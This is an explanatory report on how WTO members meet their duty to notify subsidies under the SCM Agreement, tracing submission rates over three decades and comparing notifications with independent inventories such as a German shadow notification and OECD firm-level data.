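# How WTO members comply with their duty to report subsidies

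## What members must report, and to whom

More than 160 governments use the World Trade Organization (WTO) to agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them. Several of these rules concern subsidies, which are the grants, cheap loans, tax breaks and other help that governments give to producers. A subsidy in one country can take sales from an unsubsidised competitor in another, and the competitor's government can do little about a programme it doesn't know about. WTO members have therefore promised to report their subsidies to one another at fixed intervals, in what the WTO calls notifications.

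The duty to report subsidies comes mainly from the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (the SCM Agreement), in force since 1995. (A countervailing measure is an extra import tax that a country charges to cancel out a foreign subsidy.) Members' reports, called notifications, go to the WTO's staff, the Secretariat, and then to the SCM Committee, on which every member has a seat. According to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2025), Jungsoo Hur, who chaired the Committee in October 2025, called subsidy notification the most fundamental transparency duty under the Agreement and voiced concern about chronically low submission rates. Governments report on themselves, and no inspector follows up. Thirty years of this practice provide evidence of how far a treaty can rely on self-reporting, a question that also arises for agreements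 that would require states to declare the computing power they use for AI.

### What counts as a subsidy

Under Article 1 of the SCM Agreement, a subsidy is a financial contribution by a government or public body that confers a benefit. Financial contributions include grants, loans, share purchases and loan guarantees, even though a guarantee may never lead to a payment. Tax credits qualify because the government gives up revenue that would otherwise be due. A government also makes a financial contribution when it supplies goods or services other than general infrastructure, buys goods, or directs a private bank to lend. Income and price support can also be subsidies.

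Article 1 does not define "benefit". The programme of a WTO workshop on subsidy notifications, held in November 2026, indicates that the WTO teaches officials to identify a benefit by comparison with the market. Suppose a state bank lends at 3 per cent to a firm that would pay a commercial lender 7 per cent. The firm saves four percentage points of interest, so the loan is a subsidy. At 7 per cent, the loan would still be a financial contribution, but it would confer no benefit and so would not be a subsidy. The government that made the loan has to make the initial estimate of the commercial rate.

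Members need to report a subsidy under the SCM Agreement only if it is also specific, meaning that it favours certain enterprises, industries or regions. Article 2 contains the tests:

- A subsidy is specific if the law or the granting authority explicitly restricts it to certain enterprises or industries.
- It is not specific if eligibility is automatic and follows from neutral, objective criteria written into law, such as the number of employees, and the authority sticks to them.
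- A programme that looks general on paper may still be specific in practice. The signs are that few firms use it, that one group uses most of it or receives disproportionately large amounts, or that officials have used their discretion to favour some applicants.
- Subsidies that depend on exporting, or on using domestic rather than imported goods, always count as specific, however many firms can claim them.

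Whether a regional subsidy is specific depends on access within the territory of the authority that grants it. A national subsidy for certain enterprises in one region is therefore specific, but a province's own scheme, open to every firm in the province, does not become specific merely because firms elsewhere cannot apply.

The specificity test is meant to reduce the number of policies that governments must report. Luca Rubini, a legal scholar at the universities of Milan and Birmingham, makes this point in a chapter of *The WTO as Major Driver of Sustainable Development and its Reform Process*, edited by Baroncini (2025), and adds that even experienced trade lawyers do not always find the test easy to apply. Each government applies it to its own programmes, so a programme can go unreported because officials hid it, overlooked it, or judged in good faith that it was general. These three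 cases look alike from outside.

Members also have an older and wider duty under Article XVI:1 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO took over. They must notify any subsidy, specific or not, that directly or indirectly increases exports or reduces imports. They must give its extent and nature, its estimated effect on the quantities traded, and the circumstances that make it necessary. The WTO's *Technical Cooperation Handbook on Notification Requirements* (1996), a Secretariat guide that disclaims any legal authority, combines the two duties by having members report every specific subsidy and any general one that affects trade. The GATT duty is probably narrower in practice than its wording suggests, because a government must first conclude that its own general programme is shifting trade.

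### Goods, services and farming

The SCM Agreement covers trade in goods. A Taiwan government report on an earlier WTO workshop notes that subsidies to service industries lie outside it, so a grant to an airline or a software consultancy for its services does not belong in a notification. The "services" in Article 1 are those a government provides, such as free engineering advice to a carmaker, which is a subsidy to a producer of goods.

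Farm support has its own reporting system under the Agreement on Agriculture. Kwa and Lunenborg (2019) describe the main form, a table known as DS:1, in *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Members that have made commitments on domestic farm support should file DS:1 within 90 days of the end of the year it covers. The Secretariat tracks these filings in a separate series of documents.

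The reporting systems for agricultural and general subsidies overlap. Articles 5 and 6 of the SCM Agreement, which deal with harm to other members, exclude farm products covered by the agriculture rules, but Article 25, on notification, has no such exception. Mong and Xiang's *Methodological Paper for the WTO New and Full Subsidy Notifications Database* reproduces an entry from the United States' 2021 subsidy notification that lists tax provisions for livestock and crop producers. Anyone adding up a country's reported subsidies from both systems must check for programmes that appear twice. The Fisheries Subsidies Agreement has imposed further reporting duties for fishing since September 2025.

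### When a notification is due and what goes into it

Article 25.1 sets a deadline of 30 June every year. The Handbook describes the original scheme, in which members were to file a complete report in 1995 and every third year after that, with shorter updates in the years between. Article 26 still refers to that three-year cycle.

Practice now differs from the treaty text. In the early 2000s, members reached an understanding in the SCM Committee, without amending the treaty, to submit a complete report every two years and put less emphasis on the updates. The complete report is called a new and full notification and is due on 30 June of odd-numbered years, next in 2027. The agenda of the Committee's special meeting of October 2024, which the Taiwan government has published, lists new and full notifications for 2005, 2007 and every second year up to 2023. Uruguay submitted a single document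 for both 2021 and 2023.

Article 25.3 prescribes the contents. For each subsidy a member must give:

- its form, such as a grant, loan or tax concession;
- the amount per unit of product or, where that is not possible, the total or the annual budget;
- its purpose;
- its duration;
- statistics that allow others to assess its effects on trade.

A notification should let other governments understand how each subsidy programme works and evaluate its effects on trade. If a member leaves out any of the required information, it must explain why in the notification itself (Article 25.4).

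A standard questionnaire, which Rubini traces to a 1961 GATT form, turns the list into ten numbered items. Mong and Xiang, two WTO data analysts who converted the 2021 notifications into a spreadsheet, found that governments reworded, merged, renumbered or skipped questions, so the analysts had to match questions to answers by hand. The questionnaire itself also allows answers with little detail. A member that cannot give a figure per unit may supply an explanation instead, and each member chooses which trade statistics to provide. Letting members choose the statistics weakens the item outside readers depend on most, because a budget line without production and export figures reveals little about who lost sales.

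Under Article 25.6, a member that considers it has nothing to report must tell the Secretariat so in writing. This nil notification fulfils the duty as fully as a report that lists subsidies, and both rest on the member's own judgement.

Under Article 25.7, notifying a measure does not prejudge its legal status, its effects or even its nature, so a government may report a programme and still deny that it is a subsidy. The Government of India opened one of its notifications, which covered both central and state government programmes, with a disclaimer to this effect. Rubini describes the rule as meant to give governments confidence that they can report without a rival using the information against them in a legal challenge. However, nothing in the wording stops another member from building a case on the reported amounts.

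### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, one province starts paying battery makers a fifth of the cost of new production lines. At the same time, the national government cuts the tax rate on profits from 25 to 20 per cent for every company.

The provincial grant is a direct transfer of funds by a government within the member's territory, and the level of government makes no difference. The firms receive money that no commercial investor would give them for nothing, so there is a benefit. The province restricts the grant to a single industry, so the subsidy is specific. Batteries are goods. The grant belongs in the notification, and the national government has to collect the details from the province. Filled in along the lines of the questionnaire for the deadline of 30 June 2027, the entry might look like this:

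| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Provincial Battery Investment Grant |
| Period covered | Calendar year 2026 |
| Purpose | To expand battery production in the province |
| Background and legal authority | Provincial Industry Act of 2024 and the regulation that sets the grant rate |
| Form | Grant |
| Recipients and method | Battery producers; 20 per cent of approved equipment costs, paid on proof of purchase |
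| Amount | 300 million in 2026 and 240 million in 2025; no figure per unit, because the grant depends on equipment and not on output |
| Duration | 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2028 |
| Trade statistics | Battery production, consumption, imports and exports for the three latest years available, and for 2023, the last year before the grant began |

The questionnaire's remaining item, number 8, only lets a member combine several answers under one heading. The form does not require members to name the firms that receive a subsidy. A foreign government could learn, for example, that battery producers received 300 million without learning whether one company received nearly all of it.

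The tax cut does not go in the notification. Under Article 2.2, setting or changing a generally applicable tax rate is not a specific subsidy, whichever level of government does it. The GATT duty is unlikely to apply either, because once 20 per cent is the rate for everyone, the government is not giving up revenue otherwise due. Yet if the battery makers earn 10 billion a year in taxable profit, the cut saves them 500 million a year, well above what the grant pays them. Because notifications cover selective help, a country that helps its industry through low general taxes will have less to report than one that uses grants.

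Small changes in a measure's design can change whether it must be notified. If the government had lowered the tax rate for battery makers alone, the concession would be notifiable. If the province had opened its grant to all manufacturers, and battery makers had then drawn 90 per cent of the money, the answer would depend on the test of specificity in practice, and two honest officials could disagree.

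### How other members can follow up

Under Article 25.8, any member may at any time ask another in writing about the nature and extent of a subsidy, reported or not, or why the other government thinks a measure need not be notified. The second kind of question is the treaty's main check on self-serving judgements about specificity. Article 25.9 requires a comprehensive answer "as quickly as possible" but sets no fixed deadline. If no answer comes, the member that asked can take the matter to the Committee. The October 2024 agenda listed Canada's replies to questions from the United Kingdom, but no replies from Brazil to Australia's questions or from Nepal to the United Kingdom's, though these may have come later.

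A stronger step is the counter-notification, in which one member reports another's subsidy. Under Article 25.10, the complaining member must first raise the unreported measure with the government concerned, and may bring it to the Committee's notice only if that government does not then promptly notify the measure. The complainant has to find the evidence itself. Rubini considers the tool largely unused outside a few showpiece cases.

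The Committee meets at least twice a year and examines new and full notifications at special sessions. Members can use these meetings to query a programme, the absence of a programme, or a government's failure to file anything. Article 24 gives the Committee a standing group of five independent experts, from whom it may seek an opinion on whether a measure is a subsidy. The article also allows it to set up subsidiary bodies and to seek information from any source it thinks appropriate, after informing the member in whose territory the source lies. The Committee has made little use of these powers. By Rubini's account, it has created subsidiary groups only twice, both times in 1995. The delegates are generally diplomats rather than subsidy specialists, and he sees little sense among them that the Committee itself has an interest in complete information.

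Subsidies also come up in Trade Policy Reviews, the WTO's periodic examinations of each member's overall trade policy. The largest traders are reviewed every three years, and the rest every five or seven. Subsidy notifications feed into the reviews, according to GIGA, a German research institute. The Secretariat also writes its own report for each review and can describe subsidies in it, a partial exception to its otherwise passive role. Members designed the reviews for discussion and ruled out using them as a basis for enforcing obligations or bringing disputes.

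### What the Secretariat cannot do, and the missing penalty

Between reviews, the Secretariat's work on notifications is clerical. It keeps the central registry established by a WTO decision on notification procedures, invites members to file before each deadline, and publishes yearly lists of who has and has not notified, which Kwa and Lunenborg catalogue. It also helps outsiders read the notifications. Mong and Xiang built their spreadsheet only from members' notifications and took care not to change the substance of the answers, so it lacks any programme that a government left out.

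According to Rubini, the Secretariat cannot identify a subsidy on its own initiative or assess one. He attributes this partly to the law, which gives it no such power, and partly to governments' deeply held conviction that members, not staff, run the WTO. In Article 27.6, the drafters explicitly assigned the Secretariat to calculate, at any member's request, whether a developing country has reached 3.25 per cent of world trade in a product, but they wrote no similar provision for unreported subsidies.

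Articles 25 and 26 set no penalty for failing to notify, such as a fine, a suspension of rights or a presumption against the unreported programme. Failing to notify is still a breach of the Agreement, and Article 30 lets members bring any breach to the WTO's general dispute procedure. The Handbook warned governments in 1996 that a member that did not notify risked awkward questions in the Committee and possibly a dispute. Rubini doubts that anyone would litigate over a missing notification alone. Complaints normally challenge the subsidy itself, and a complainant would struggle to show which trade benefit it had lost because of the missing notification. By contrast, a member that loses a case over a prohibited subsidy must withdraw the subsidy without delay, and if it does not, the winner may retaliate.

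The Agreement at first offered some rewards for reporting. Members could protect certain research, regional and environmental subsidies from challenge by notifying them in advance, and countries moving from central planning to a market economy had seven years to phase out prohibited subsidies that they had notified. The protection lapsed after five years, when the Committee did not extend it, and the transition period ended at the start of 2002. Developing countries can still gain protection from some WTO complaints by notifying the subsidies they grant as part of a privatisation programme, such as debt forgiveness. The treaty text provides no reward or penalty for the ordinary subsidy notification, and some members have since proposed firm deadlines and penalties for it.

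## How many members report, and how late

By 30 October 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, 73 WTO members (44 per cent) had filed the subsidy notification for 2025 and 93 had not. According to the WTO, the submission rate for the first reporting cycle, in 1995, was 77 per cent. Both rates include nil notifications.

The Secretariat keeps these statistics in a compendium, document G/SCM/W/546, which it updates twice a year. The twenty-first revision came out on 30 September 2026. The WTO's *Convening Notice* (2024) for an earlier meeting lists the compendium under an agenda item on the "timeliness and completeness" of notifications, but the submission rate measures neither, because a member counts as having filed once its document arrives, even if it is late or incomplete.

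The European Union (EU) has a large effect on the total because it and its 27 member states each count as separate WTO members. According to ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026), the SCM Committee reviewed the 2025 reports of the EU and 23 of its states in April 2026. It reviewed those of the last four states in October. The EU and its states thus make up 28 of the 73 filers. Only 45 of the other 138 WTO members, about a third, had filed.

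The fall from 77 to 44 per cent overstates the change, because governments have had three decades to send in reports for 1995 and only sixteen months for 2025. A fair comparison would measure each cycle after the same length of time. The rate for 1995 was 75 per cent in March 2019, when the Secretariat put the share of members that had not filed at 25 per cent, as the journalist Atieno reported. Late filing probably explains the two-point rise since then, although a change in the number of members counted for 1995 could also explain it.

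### Late reports and missing ones

Successive chairs of the Committee have read out the number of missing reports, so a cycle can be followed over time. The earlier figures appeared in news articles by Steel Market Update (2016), Atieno (two in 2019), Mercojuris (*OMC califica de bajo nivel de cumplimiento de las prescripciones* and *En la reunión del Comité de Subvenciones de la OMC*) and Kanth (2024, in *Trade*). The two Mercojuris articles give the day and month of the meetings but not the year. Baliño's *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist* (2020) places the 27 October meeting in 2020. The 27 April meeting must have been in 2021, because slightly fewer reports were missing than in October 2020 and the 2021 reports were not yet due.

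Number of members that had not filed, by the year of the notification:

| Date of statement | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2016 | 57 | 63 | 89 | – | – | – | – | – | Steel Market Update |
| 30 April 2019 | – | 55 | 62 | 77 | – | – | – | – | Atieno |
| November 2019 | – | – | 60 | 72 | 95 | – | – | – | Atieno |
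| 27 October 2020 | – | – | 58 | 68 | 83 | – | – | – | Mercojuris |
| 27 April 2021 | – | – | 57 | 67 | 80 | – | – | – | Mercojuris |
| 23 April 2024 | – | – | – | – | 72 | 83 | 90 | – | Kanth |
| 30 April 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 80 | 78 | 100 | ABS News Service |
| 30 October 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 93 | WTO |

According to the chair, 69 of the WTO's 164 members at the time had filed by the 30 June deadline. The 95 in the row for November 2019 is the remainder, so it may be the number of members that had not filed as of June rather than in November.

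The 2015 cycle has the longest record. Sixteen months after the deadline, 75 of the 164 members had reported. Another 27 had reported by April 2019, but only five more by April 2021, almost six years after the deadline. Of the 107 members that reported, 32 were therefore more than sixteen months late. The 57 that still had not reported had probably given up on that cycle. By then the reports for 2017 and 2019 were also overdue, and a ministry with only one or two people for the task has little reason to start with the oldest.

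A member that skips one cycle may still report in another. In April 2026, 80 members had not filed for 2021 and 78 had not filed for 2023, so at least two had filed for 2023 but not for 2021. At least seven members that had not filed for 2023 by April 2024 have since filed for 2025: Albania, Cambodia, Croatia, El Salvador, Ghana, Jordan and Mexico.

About as many members file in the first year or so after the deadline in recent cycles as in older ones, but fewer file later. Sixteen months after the deadline, 75 members had filed for 2015, 81 for 2019 and 73 for 2025. Members filed another 29 reports for 2015 over roughly the next three years, but only 11 more for 2019 over the next three and a half. For 2021, 80 reports were still missing after 58 months, compared with 60 for 2015 after 53 months. Much of the past decade's decline therefore comes from governments that miss the first year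 or so, which have become less likely to file at all. Early filing may now be declining too, since 100 reports for 2025 were missing after ten months, compared with 90 for 2023.

### Did new members bring the rate down?

*Transparency at the WTO*, a 2020 briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the compliance rate has fallen because new members have joined while the number of countries that comply has stayed stable. The Secretariat's note of March 2019 also linked the rise in non-filing to the growth in membership.

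The number of filers appears to have been about the same for 1995 and 2021, but it was higher in between. The WTO had 112 members at the end of 1995, and 77 per cent of 112 is about 86, though the number would be lower if the Secretariat counts only those that had joined by the June deadline. For 2015, 104 members had filed within four and a half years. For 2021, at most 86 had filed by April 2026. The WTO has gained only two members since October 2016, so enlargement cannot explain the drop.

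The dates on which members joined allow a sharper test. Kanth names 88 of the roughly 90 members that had not filed for 2023 by April 2024. Of those 88, 52 had joined the WTO by the end of 1995 and 36 joined later. Treating every other member as having filed gives the following rates, which the two unnamed members would lower slightly:

| Joined the WTO | Members in April 2024 | Filed for 2023 | Submission rate |
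|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1995 | 112 | 60 | 54% |
| 1996 or later | 52 | 16 | 31% |

Newer members report less often, but the rate among the original members has also fallen, from 77 to 54 per cent. Twelve more of the missing reports for 2023 had arrived by April 2026, but even if all twelve came from original members, the rate for that group would be only 64 per cent.

If the original members had kept filing at 77 per cent while the newer ones filed as they did, the overall rate for 2023 would have been about 62 per cent in April 2024, rather than 45 per cent. By this rough estimate, new members account for a little under half of the fall since 1995. Their share would be somewhat larger if the reports for 2023 had been given as long to arrive as those for 1995. CSIS's explanation is therefore partly right for the WTO's first two decades, when membership grew quickly, but it does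 not work for the period since 2016.

### Which members do not file

In *WTO Reform*, a working paper for the Indian research institute ICRIER, Hoda (2023) judges that the top 50 or so trading nations comply reasonably well with goods notification requirements in general. Hoda attributes the shortfall mainly to the least developed countries (the United Nations' category for the poorest states), island states and other developing countries with small administrations. This assessment fits subsidy reports less well.

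About 25 of the 88 members on Kanth's list are least developed countries, and some 14 others are small island states. More than half are neither. The list includes six members of the G20 group of large economies: India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. It also includes all six Gulf monarchies, which could afford the staff to prepare reports. Lack of capacity must be only one of the reasons for missing reports.

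Some of the large economies did report, but late. India has since filed for 2023, and Mexico has filed for 2025. The only Russian report on the Committee's agenda in October 2026 was for 2019. Poor countries can file too. Burkina Faso, Cambodia, Comoros, The Gambia, Haiti and Lesotho are all least developed countries, and all six have filed for 2025. Comoros joined the WTO only in 2024.

The Committee's chair said in October 2016 that many of the members with missing notifications had never submitted one or had last done so long ago, Steel Market Update reported. In May 2026, the United States complained that some members had not submitted required goods notifications for decades, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms* (2026).

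All but 55 members had filed for 2013 by April 2019, so no more than 55 can have failed to report in every cycle up to then. The true number is probably well below that, because different members skip different cycles. Members also sometimes report after long gaps. Atieno reported that in November 2019 the United States told the Committee that 17 of the 26 biggest providers of fisheries subsidies had notified them, some for the first time in 20 years.

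### The rate for all goods notifications

World Trade Scanner reports that the submission rate for notifications across all the goods agreements rose from 77.6 per cent in 2024 to 78.7 per cent at the end of 2025. The 2025 rate is almost 35 percentage points higher than the rate for the 2025 subsidy reports.

However, the 44 per cent refers to one report in one cycle, while the goods rate combines many kinds of notification. The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) describes a new annual report that members ordered in November 2026. It will cover 92 requirements under 18 WTO bodies and include indicators of timeliness as well as submission rates.

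Some of the goods requirements are also much easier to keep up with. Kwa and Lunenborg cite a 1996 count of 175 notification obligations or procedures in the goods agreements. Of these, 26 recurred at regular intervals, 43 applied only once, and 106 applied only when a government took a particular action. Nobody can calculate a submission rate for the last group without knowing how many such actions governments took, so the overall rate is presumably based mostly on recurring and one-off notifications. A member that has made a one-off notification remains compliant for good.

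Nineteen members that had received extra time to end their export subsidies owed the SCM Committee a final notification by 30 June 2016. By April 2026, 15 of them had filed, according to ABS News Service. That 79 per cent submission rate is close to the goods average, but the other four reports were by then almost ten years late.

Combining several subsidy cycles gives a closer comparison. The latest available counts for the eight cycles from 2011 to 2025 give an overall submission rate of about 58 per cent. Some of those counts are several years old, and a few more reports have probably arrived since. The rate for subsidy notifications still seems lower than the rate for goods notifications in general, but by about 20 percentage points instead of 35.

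Compliance is also partial for farm support. Kwa and Lunenborg found that, by February 2019, only 17 members had filed every annual DS:1 table they owed, while 31 had never filed one. They also note that the United States had filed 96 per cent of its tables but was usually at least two years behind with its agriculture notifications. A member can therefore have a high cumulative filing rate even if it always files late.

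### Nil reports and long ones

By April 2024, 81 members had filed reports for the 2021 cycle. Mong and Xiang list 64 members whose reports for that cycle contained substantive information as of May 2023, so at most 17 of the 81, or about a fifth, were nil notifications. The EU and its states again account for 28 of the 64, and the other 36 are roughly a quarter of the members outside the EU.

The United States has argued that many of the missing goods notifications would be nil, meaning the member had nothing to report. If this were true of subsidies, less information would be lost than the number of missing reports suggests. It may well be true of some small island states, but it seems much less likely for Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which had not submitted their 2023 subsidy notifications by April 2024.

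A one-line nil notification and a list of 500 programmes each count as one submission in the submission rate. Counting programmes instead would not solve the problem, because governments divide up their support differently. Mong and Xiang warn users of their database not to treat each row as a separate programme, because the periods covered vary and a slight change in a programme's name between years sometimes makes it appear twice in one notification.

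The rate also gives Liechtenstein the same weight as China. The United States, China, Japan and the EU have all filed for 2025, so the members that have reported account for far more than 44 per cent of world trade. For the largest subsidisers, the main weakness is therefore more likely to be programmes left out of a notification than a failure to file one.

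## What independent inventories find missing from the reports

Germany files its subsidy notifications, so it counts as having reported in the submission rate. For 2006 it notified 11 subsidies worth €1.25 billion, but *WTO Subsidy Notifications* (Thöne and Dobroschke, 2008) lists 180 that it should have notified, worth €10.8 billion. The two economists, from the FiFo Institute at the University of Cologne, used only public documents to compile this shadow notification, an outsider's reconstruction of what a government should have notified.

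### How outsiders measure completeness

A notification's completeness is the share of a member's notifiable subsidies that it contains, by number or by value. The notification supplies the top of that fraction. Outsiders have to build the bottom themselves, in four steps:

1. Collect evidence of support. The main sources are government budgets, tax-expenditure reports (which list the revenue a government gives up through tax breaks) and company accounts, in which some firms disclose the grants they receive.
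2. Decide which programmes the government had to notify. Thöne and Dobroschke apply the easiest tests first. They set aside services and farming before they apply the treaty's definition of a specific subsidy.
3. Put a value on each programme. A grant is worth the amount paid, and a tax break the revenue forgone. A cheap loan is worth the interest that the borrower saves.
4. Match the list against the notification, and divide the notified number or value by the total.

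The second step leaves the most room for disagreement, mainly over specificity.

### The German shadow notification

Germany suited the exercise because it published far more about its subsidies at home than it reported to the WTO. The federal government had published a subsidy report every two years for four decades. Thöne and Dobroschke took the federal programmes from the 2007 edition, which gave actual figures for 2006. For the 16 states they used budgets, mostly for 2007. The states have almost no taxing powers of their own, so their spending budgets cover most of their subsidies.

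One scheme, which the federal government and the states jointly finance to help weaker regions, made up more than 81 per cent of the value Germany notified. The other ten entries were three federal subsidies and seven from individual states. The document carelessly and repeatedly put the joint scheme at €1 million instead of more than €1 billion, yet it gave Berlin's only entry, a reduction in ground rents for manufacturers, to the last cent (€39,785.27). Thöne and Dobroschke thought officials had compiled some entries "with the clear expectation that nobody will ever read them".

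| | Notified | Found | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of subsidies | 11 | 180 | 6% |
| Value | €1.25 billion | €10.8 billion | 12% |

Even the 12 per cent depends on the regional scheme, which Germany reported more or less in full. The scheme's entries in the study's annex add up to about €1.03 billion, close to the amount that Germany notified. The other ten subsidies it notified came to less than €0.24 billion, while the rest of the shadow list came to about €9.8 billion, so outside the scheme the notification was roughly 2 per cent complete.

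Four federal energy programmes account for €6.8 billion of the shadow total:

- tax relief for biofuels (€2.14 billion);
- electricity tax relief for energy-intensive industry (€1.70 billion);
- aid to hard-coal producers (€1.65 billion);
- tax relief for plants that generate heat and power together (€1.33 billion).

Each of the four is more than five times as large as the ten smaller notified subsidies combined, so Germany cannot have notified any of them at full value.

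The states ran 151 of the 180 programmes that Germany left out but supplied only 15 per cent of the money. Most of the missing money was therefore federal, and the federal government had listed it in the subsidy report it published in autumn 2007. Germany's notification reached the WTO that November. Difficulty in getting figures from state governments can explain why many programmes were missing, but it accounts for little of the money.

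### Which judgements drive the two ratios

The ratio by number depends heavily on how programmes are divided up. The joint regional scheme is one entry in Germany's notification but 16 in the shadow list, one for the federal share and 15 for the states. If those 16 are merged, Germany notified 11 subsidies out of 165. Very small programmes affect the ratio more. Forestry and fishing account for 72 of the 180 entries but no more than €100 million. A separate count by size shows that 24 programmes each pay out less than €100,000 a year, and the two smallest only €2,000. The SCM Agreement sets no minimum size, so governments must notify all of them, although no other government would challenge them. Thöne and Dobroschke suspect that the burden of reporting them makes officials less willing to report at all. A threshold of €10 million would have left 41 programmes with 98 per cent of the value.

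The ratio by value depends on which large programmes count as specific. Thöne and Dobroschke followed the rule "When in doubt, notify!" and so included some that a government could reasonably contest. For example, they counted all regional aid, though they acknowledged that Article 2.2 refers only to aid for "certain enterprises" in a region. A government might also call some of the energy tax relief general, because it was available across mining and manufacturing. It is unclear which industries ultimately gain from the relief for combined heat and power, and a tax reduction for dental work arguably concerns a service.

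The annex lists every programme with its amount, so it is possible to recalculate the ratio without the contested entries:

| Version of the shadow list | Value (€ billion) | Share that Germany notified |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 10.8 | 12% |
| Without programmes under €10 million | 10.6 | 12% |
| Without regional aid outside the joint scheme | 9.5 | 13% |
| Without energy tax relief across manufacturing | 8.7 | 14% |
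| Without the heat-and-power and dental tax relief | 9.2 | 14% |
| Without any of the above | 5.6 | 22% |
| As published, plus the renewable electricity scheme | 14.1 | 9% |

Even with every exclusion applied, Germany notified less than a quarter of its subsidies by value. Nearly all of the remaining €5.6 billion consists of the joint regional scheme, the biofuel relief, and coal aid from the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It would be hard to argue that aid to coal or biofuel producers is open to industry in general.

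The last row concerns a law that made private electricity suppliers pay above-market prices to producers of renewable power. This cost €3.3 billion in 2006, but the money never passed through a government budget. Thöne and Dobroschke believed that the WTO definition covers such schemes, because it includes payments that a government directs private bodies to make, but they left the scheme out because no official German subsidy figure included it. They also left out local governments, one-off state grants and the programmes of specialised state banks. Their list also omits Berlin's ground-rent reduction, presumably because lost income does not appear in a spending budget. Their figures are therefore too low in some places and perhaps too high in others.

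The German government called the list "altogether too extensive" when a parliamentary committee asked about it, according to IISD's *German government reacts to criticism over WTO subsidy notifications*. IISD, the International Institute for Sustainable Development, is a Canadian think tank whose Global Subsidies Initiative commissioned the study. The government argued that it should not have to notify subsidies when it was doubtful whether they distorted trade. This defence is weak because the trade test comes from the older GATT duty, not the SCM Agreement.

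The German government also denied that its record was one of the worst among rich countries and pointed out that the United States had notified subsidies only up to 2004. IISD replied that the latest American notification ran to 171 pages and the German one to 11. Germany had reported more promptly than the United States but left out most of its support.

Neither ratio can be applied to other countries. The study covers one member for one year, two decades ago, and its authors picked Germany partly because its notifications already looked sparse. From a cursory look at other members' notifications, they had the impression that many governments under-report, but they did not measure this.

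### Starting from the companies

A shadow notification like the German one needs detailed budgets, which many governments do not publish. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has instead spent nearly a decade estimating what each firm received from any level of government, starting from company accounts. Governments' own disclosure is "often partial and limited, if existent at all", according to the OECD's *Industrial subsidies*.

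An early study in the OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* series covered 17 large aluminium firms. They received $70 billion in support between 2013 and 2017, and five Chinese-owned firms took 85 per cent of it, according to *Global Aluminium Associations approves new OECD report on state enterprises & subsidies*, an article from the metals news service SMM. That averages about $2.4 billion a year for each of the five. The OECD also found heavy support in the Gulf states. Subsidies early in the production chain helped firms further down, such as makers of semi-finished aluminium products. A notification that names only the direct recipients would not show this benefit.

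A later OECD study looked at 21 semiconductor firms. Chip companies rely less on debt than aluminium producers do. When the OECD returned to the subject in 2026, it noted that some governments have supported national champions by buying their shares. Such purchases can look like ordinary investments.

The OECD then combined its work into a database called MAGIC (Manufacturing Groups and Industrial Corporations). *How governments back the largest manufacturing firms* (OECD, 2025) used it to study firms in 14 sectors and found that around half had received subsidies in every year with data. The amounts were modest on average relative to revenue, but larger in heavy industry, in semiconductors and among firms based in China.

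In June 2026 the OECD released a public version covering 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups in 15 sectors from 2005 to 2024. It counts government grants, concessions on corporate income tax, and below-market loans. The OECD put these at $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3 per cent of the firms' sales. Only 2023 had a higher total. Over the whole period, firms based in China received on average three to eight times as much support, relative to revenue, as firms based in OECD countries. Chinese semiconductor firms received support worth nearly 10 per cent of their revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a long-run world average for the sector of just over 2 per cent.

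Dividing a country's notified total by its MAGIC total would not give a completeness ratio like the German one, because the two totals cover different things. The public MAGIC data group firms by region, and the OECD assigns each firm to its headquarters or main place of production, so a tax break that an American company receives in China counts under North America. Notifications list programmes and usually do not name recipients. MAGIC also leaves out all smaller firms, and some of the tax concessions it includes may be open to every company and therefore not notifiable.

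The company figures show where notifications are likely to fall short. A company's accounts include a grant from a city even if the national government doesn't know about it. The OECD says that some notifications have left out subsidies from subnational governments, which can be considerable, and that members disagree about what the definition of a subsidy covers.

### Below-market loans and equity

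Cheap loans are the clearest case of support that a company-level study can detect and a notification is likely to miss. Suppose a steelmaker owes $10 billion to state banks at 3 per cent interest, and a private lender would have charged 5 per cent. The steelmaker saves $200 million a year. No ministry pays out this sum, so it does not appear in any budget. The only sign of it is that the company's interest bill looks low for the amount it owes.

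Governments can also subsidize a company by buying its shares and accepting a lower return than private investors would. If a state fund puts $1 billion into a chipmaker and accepts a return of 2 per cent, when private investors would have demanded 10 per cent for the same risk, the company gains $80 million a year. This kind of subsidy is harder to establish than a cheap loan because returns on shares are uncertain, and a low return may be the result of an honest mistake. MAGIC's totals for industries such as semiconductors are probably too low because it does not yet include below-market equity, which the OECD is working to add.

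The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2021) found that below-market finance was large and common in aluminium, cement, glass and ceramics, and solar panels. That work covered more than 300 firms in 13 sectors, according to the Aluminum Association, an American industry group. It included 32 aluminium companies with 70 per cent of the world market. Chinese companies received most of the below-market loans, and China's support was worth 4 to 7 per cent of annual revenue.

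A government can defend leaving such finance out of its notification by arguing that the bank lent on commercial terms and so conferred no benefit, that the bank is not a public body, or that it lends to all industries and favours none. Outsiders cannot easily refute these claims without knowing the terms of individual loans. The officials who draft the notification may also have no access to the bank's loan book.

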